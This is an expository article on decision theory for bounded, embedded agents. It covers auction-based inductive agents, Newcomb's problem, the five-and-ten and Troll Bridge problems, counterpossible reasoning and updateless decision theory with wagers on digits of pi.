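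Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance so that it can be tested again.

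In one version, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. The allowances total about 12.3 over the first 1,000 rounds, which limits the agent's average overestimation over those rounds to about 0.012. Fair testing takes far longer. If another hypothesis bids 0.5 every round, the tenth hypothesis on the list cannot outbid it until its own allowances add up to more than 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds.

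The agent must also be slightly slower than the slowest hypotheses it considers. Otherwise a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

### An offer that reacts to the choice

Now suppose the agent can take a sure payoff of 0.5 or a reactive option. The reactive option is worth 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses the sure payoff, and 0 if the program chooses the reactive option.

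A logically omniscient agent knows what its own program will do. If the program will take the sure 0.5, the reactive option is worth 1, so the agent should take the reactive option. If the program will take the reactive option, that option is worth 0, so the agent should take the sure 0.5. In both cases the best choice differs from the one the agent knows it will make, so no deterministic agent can be logically omniscient and always choose the best option here.

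A boundedly rational inductive agent that faces a long series of these offers avoids this problem. One hypothesis recommends the sure 0.5 and always correctly predicts a reward of 0.5, so the agent's estimate eventually stays at 0.5 or above. Its average reward must match that estimate. The reactive option yields 0 every time the agent takes it, so the agent must take the sure 0.5 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It can reject the hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for the reactive option, because every test of that hypothesis yields 0.

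Someone might still object that the agent always passes up a reward of 1. Much of the literature on learning from repeated choices judges an agent by its *regret*, the difference between what it earned and what the best alternative would have earned. In this problem, a deterministic agent has a regret of 0.5 per round whatever it does. An agent can bring its average regret down to 0 if it can toss coins that the offer doesn't depend on, but Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible to require this, partly because minimising regret can mean minimising reward.

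In their example, an agent chooses option A with probability p and option B otherwise. The payoff of A is 1/4 + p/2, and the payoff of B is p/4 higher.

| Probability of choosing A | A pays | B pays | Agent's average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimises regret always chooses B and earns a third of what it could have had. This problem is a version of *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the original, an agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box that holds a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the choice can no longer change their contents. Boundedly rational inductive agents learn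 to take only the closed box because they earn more that way.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a simulation in which the predictor reads the agent's policy but is sometimes wrong. If the small sum is a tenth of the large one, taking only the closed box is best when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and taking both is best when it is right less often. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy. But it had full information about how rewards depended on its policy, which an agent that reasons about its own code usually has to work out.

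### When two such agents meet

In a game, each player's payoff depends on a choice that the other player is trying to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, a result showing that many different outcomes are stable. If any pattern of joint choices in a two-player game gives each player more on average than that player can guarantee itself with one fixed action, then some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents settles into that pattern or one arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, every such agent earns at least its guaranteed amount in the long run.

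Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma both players get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting guarantees 0.3, so the theorem allows steady cooperation. The agents in the proof cooperate in most rounds, and each estimates a reward of, say, 0.4. Occasionally, one of them tests a hypothesis that promises more. When it tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 1, the other agent defects in the same round. The test yields 0.3, which is 0.7 less than promised, so the hypothesis's record falls by 0.7 and the first agent has a reason to keep rejecting it.

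This result shows that such agents can cooperate even though each cares only about the current round, but it doesn't show that they will. The agents reject defection only because they happen to test it in rounds when the other agent also defects. If they tested it in ordinary rounds, they would find that it yields a payoff of 1. The criterion sets how often an agent must test a hypothesis, but it doesn't require the tests to be representative.

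The theory has other limits that matter to the planning agent. It covers only repeated problems, and an agent that meets the criterion may choose badly for any finite number of rounds. The agent also learns to maximise the reward for the present decision and ignores how that decision affects later ones. Finally, the theory gives no odds for a single bet on a conjecture such as Goldbach's. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could give such odds, or tell an agent how to make the best use of ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem.

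### The five-and-ten problem

An agent with only one decision to make could read its own code and surroundings and try to prove what each option leads to, instead of learning by trial and error. Demski and Garrabrant describe how this approach can fail even when the agent is only choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

The agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it receives whichever one it takes. It first spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x dollars, and if I take the 10, I get y dollars". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

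It seems the agent will find no such proof and take the 10. But suppose there is a proof of the statement P, "if I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get 0 dollars".

1. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.
2. It gets 5 dollars, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10. In standard logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.

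So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It is logically correct, so the agent cannot find a mistake in it by thinking for longer.

An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it will take the 5, the usual formula for the probability of getting 10 dollars given that it takes the 10 yields 0/0. People also know that they would take the 10, and when asked what would have happened if they had taken the 5, they may give an odd answer such as "I'd have to be blind". They still choose correctly because the odd answers concern the option they don't want.

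No agent can be sure of its hardware, but this doubt doesn't solve the problem. An agent that is 95% sure of its situation can still find the spurious proof when it reasons about that 95% case. Doubt also doesn't make the agent's expectations sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to go badly because a damaged agent would do many other foolish things. If that is its only reason for going left, its choice isn't based on any evidence about the paths themselves.

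### Troll Bridge

A more direct remedy is the *chicken rule*. If the agent becomes certain that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately. As long as its reasoning is consistent, the agent can't prove in advance that it will leave the 10 dollars, so the spurious proof fails.

The Troll Bridge problem shows that the chicken rule allows a different bad proof. Demski presented the problem, and its main results are Sam Eisenstat's. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay where it is for a payoff of 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, but only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the simplest version, the dumb reason is the chicken rule. The agent is certain of whatever it can prove, and it takes the action with the higher expected value unless the chicken rule applies.

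Let B be the statement "if I cross, I get −10".

1. Suppose the agent can prove B. Then it is certain that crossing pays −10, which is worse than staying.
2. Suppose it crosses all the same. It cannot have crossed because crossing looked better, so the chicken rule must have made it cross.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. So if B is provable, B is true.
4. The agent can follow this argument too, so by Löb's theorem it proves B.

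The agent is now certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it stays. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs, so the agent would stay even if the explosion lowered its score by only a millionth of a point. Yet if it had crossed because it expected to be safe, the bridge would have held.

Some readers think that the agent is right not to cross. That is a good defence of an agent that acts only on proofs and faces a troll who blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent, because that agent can never prove that its logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But an agent with credences should be able to judge that the bridge will probably hold and that the gain is worth a small risk. It can't do so here because the proof makes it certain that crossing leads to the worst outcome.

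### Forced exploration

Many learning programs *explore*, meaning they occasionally take a random action. If an agent explores in 1% of rounds and can't predict which, it never becomes certain of its next action, and it gets real data about every option. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, it would soon see that taking the 10 pays 10.

Demski and Garrabrant object that an action taken at random can have different effects from the same action taken as a policy. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a theft that happens only through a rare random step, so the agent benefits when it explores stealing. But if the agent concluded from this that it should steal as a policy, it wouldn't get the job.

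A troll can also treat exploration as a dumb reason to cross. Demski has argued that even a logical inductor that explores might cross for a long time, then find the Löbian proof and stop. *Passing Troll Bridge* gives a partial answer for a version in which the payoff is 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying, and 0 for crossing while exploring.

The answer adds a wealthy trader to the inductor's market. This trader buys tickets on a safe crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, which keeps their price above 50 cents. Crossing then looks better than staying, so the agent crosses. Most of the tickets pay a dollar, so traders who bet against the wealthy trader tend to lose their money.

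In Garrabrant and colleagues' original algorithm, a proof that crossing is bad would let another trader place an enormous bet without risk and overwhelm the wealthy trader. The new version limits how many tickets a trader can exchange at once. According to the post, this keeps the good properties proved for logical inductors. But the argument assumes that evidence about past crossings arrives without bias, and one step relies on a plausible claim about gambling that the post doesn't prove. The post's author calls the solution "custom-designed and horribly hacky" and expects that a proper solution won't need exploration.

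### Counterpossible reasoning

A *counterpossible* is a claim about what would be the case if something logically impossible were true. If an agent's code guarantees that it will take the 5, it has to evaluate a counterpossible to work out what would happen if it took the 10. Standard logic doesn't help, because it counts every such claim as true.

In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, a commenter develops the suggestion that the agent compare the lengths of proofs. If the agent can prove both "if I take the 10, I get 10" and "if I take the 10, I get 0", it believes the claim with the shorter proof. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can prove the sensible claim by reading a few lines of code, while the spurious one needs a longer proof that uses Löb's theorem.

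Unfortunately, this depends on how simply the world's code is written. Demski and Garrabrant point out that we could replace that code with a program that behaves identically but is much harder to analyse. The proof of the sensible claim would then be longer, but the spurious proof would not, because it barely uses the world's code. Proof lengths also depend on which theorems an agent already has, so two agents could disagree about the same counterpossible just because they had learned different theorems.

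*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes another attempt, which allows some inconsistency. The method assigns each complete theory a quality, which is the probability that the theory satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement, so a consistent theory has quality 1. A statement's quality is the highest quality of any complete theory that contains it, so a false claim about a digit of pi could still have a fairly high quality. The method had problems with claims of the form "if this digit of pi were different, the agent would do that", which are the claims it had to evaluate.

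### Learned estimates

Boundedly rational inductive agents avoid counterpossibles altogether. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, the hypothesis that recommends taking the 10 and predicts a payoff of 10 dollars is right whenever it is tested, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent has to test it regardless of what it can prove. Because the agent chooses by auction and each choice tests the highest-bidding hypothesis, there is no separate exploration step for a troll to punish.

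However, to keep rejecting an option, a learning agent may have to test it infinitely often by taking it, which is impossible if the option could destroy the agent. The folk theorem also shows that test results can mislead an agent if its tests coincide with unusual behaviour by others.

A conventional Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment, including other agents' policies, but treats its own policy as a free choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* keeps the Bayesian method but makes the agent uncertain about its own policy too. The agent can then treat its own action as evidence about similar agents, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. It avoids 0/0 as long as it gives every action some probability. This doesn't by itself answer the cosmic ray example, because an agent's expectations about an action it almost never takes come largely from its starting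 assumptions.

### A wager on a digit that the predictor knows

Suppose a reliable predictor has calculated the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it is odd, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 had it been even. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* specifies that the agent can calculate the digit after receiving the offer, but must settle on a way of deciding before then, when it can't. Should the agent pay after calculating that the digit is 8?

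The best argument for paying starts from the agent's credence before the calculation, when it thought the digit was equally likely to be even or odd. At that point, a program that pays had an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and a program that refuses had an expected gain of $0. An agent that could rewrite itself before the calculation would therefore choose to be one that pays. If it expected to refuse later, it would have a reason to distrust its later self.

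*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, generalises this advice: an agent should do whatever its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. In a reply to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky says that an updateless agent still learns, but uses new information in the way its past self would have wanted.

Demski and Garrabrant show the advantage with a card game that doesn't involve a strange predictor. Alice gets a high or a low card and may reveal it. Bob then states his credence p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she sees a low card, she can reveal it and lose nothing. But if she always reveals low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never reveals a card, Bob says 0.5 and she always loses 25 cents. The same reasoning applies if her secret is a digit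 of pi that only she has had time to calculate.

The best argument for refusing is that the agent now knows the digit is 8, and that it could never have been anything else. A coin could at least have landed tails, but here the agent would give up $10 for the sake of a case that contradicts arithmetic. If that is reasonable, an agent that once doubted whether 2 + 2 = 4 should also pay someone who asks for money because 2 + 2 = 4.

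The wager may not even be well defined. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have had to determine what the agent would do after checking that the digit was even, but a correct check would have shown that it was odd. The predictor could make the part of the agent's program that calculates the digit return "even" and see what the program does. But different ways of altering the program might give different results, and the agent may not know which one the predictor uses.

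*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* discusses a case in which sticking to an earlier credence looks much worse. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes: the left one contains a live bomb, and the right one is safe but costs $100. A predictor that errs only once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it expected the agent to take the right box. An agent disposed to take the left box would almost always find it empty and save $100, so functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, recommends taking the left box even when the agent can see the bomb in it.

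A predictor that already knows the digits could also exploit an agent that pays, by making the offer only for even digits and collecting $10 every time. Whether the agent should pay therefore depends partly on how the predictor chose the question. If the predictor first tossed a coin to decide whether the agent has to pay on an even or an odd digit, the wager is really on the coin, so it is fair even for someone who has always known the digit.

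Demski and colleagues suggest that the right answer also depends on what the predictor takes into account. They consider a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. The agent sees some practice tosses before the predictor makes the official one. If the official toss lands heads, the agent must decide whether to pay $10. If it lands tails, the agent gets $100 if it would have paid on heads.

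If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use those tosses to estimate the probability of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. After nine heads in nine tosses, the probability is exactly 10/11, so one more head would be a reason to refuse. But if the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its calculations like these tosses, using them unless it has a good reason not to.

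Nobody yet knows how to build such an agent, partly because a logical inductor's earliest credences are a poor basis for commitments. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor whose changes in credence count as ordinary Bayesian updates on observations, but Demski and colleagues say several problems remain.

Another commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposes a simpler rule: an agent should act on the results of its own calculations but stay updateless about observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse to pay in the wager on pi, but the commenter expects such wagers to be rare. Martín Soto, who wrote the post, replies that similar situations may be common in bargaining, where an agent that commits before thinking can put pressure on one that thinks first. If several agents do this based on different early credences, their commitments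 may conflict and leave them all worse off.

The two sides disagree less about an agent that sees the wager coming and can bind itself before it calculates. By its credences at that time, binding itself to pay has an expected value of $45. Soto objects that the agent has to commit when it has thought about very little. It needs to commit after its credences stop being nearly arbitrary but before it knows the digit. For a remote digit of pi, it has plenty of time to do this, because long before it can calculate that digit, it can learn that about half of pi's digits are even. It may have no such period for a unique question, such as whether its current search will ever halt.
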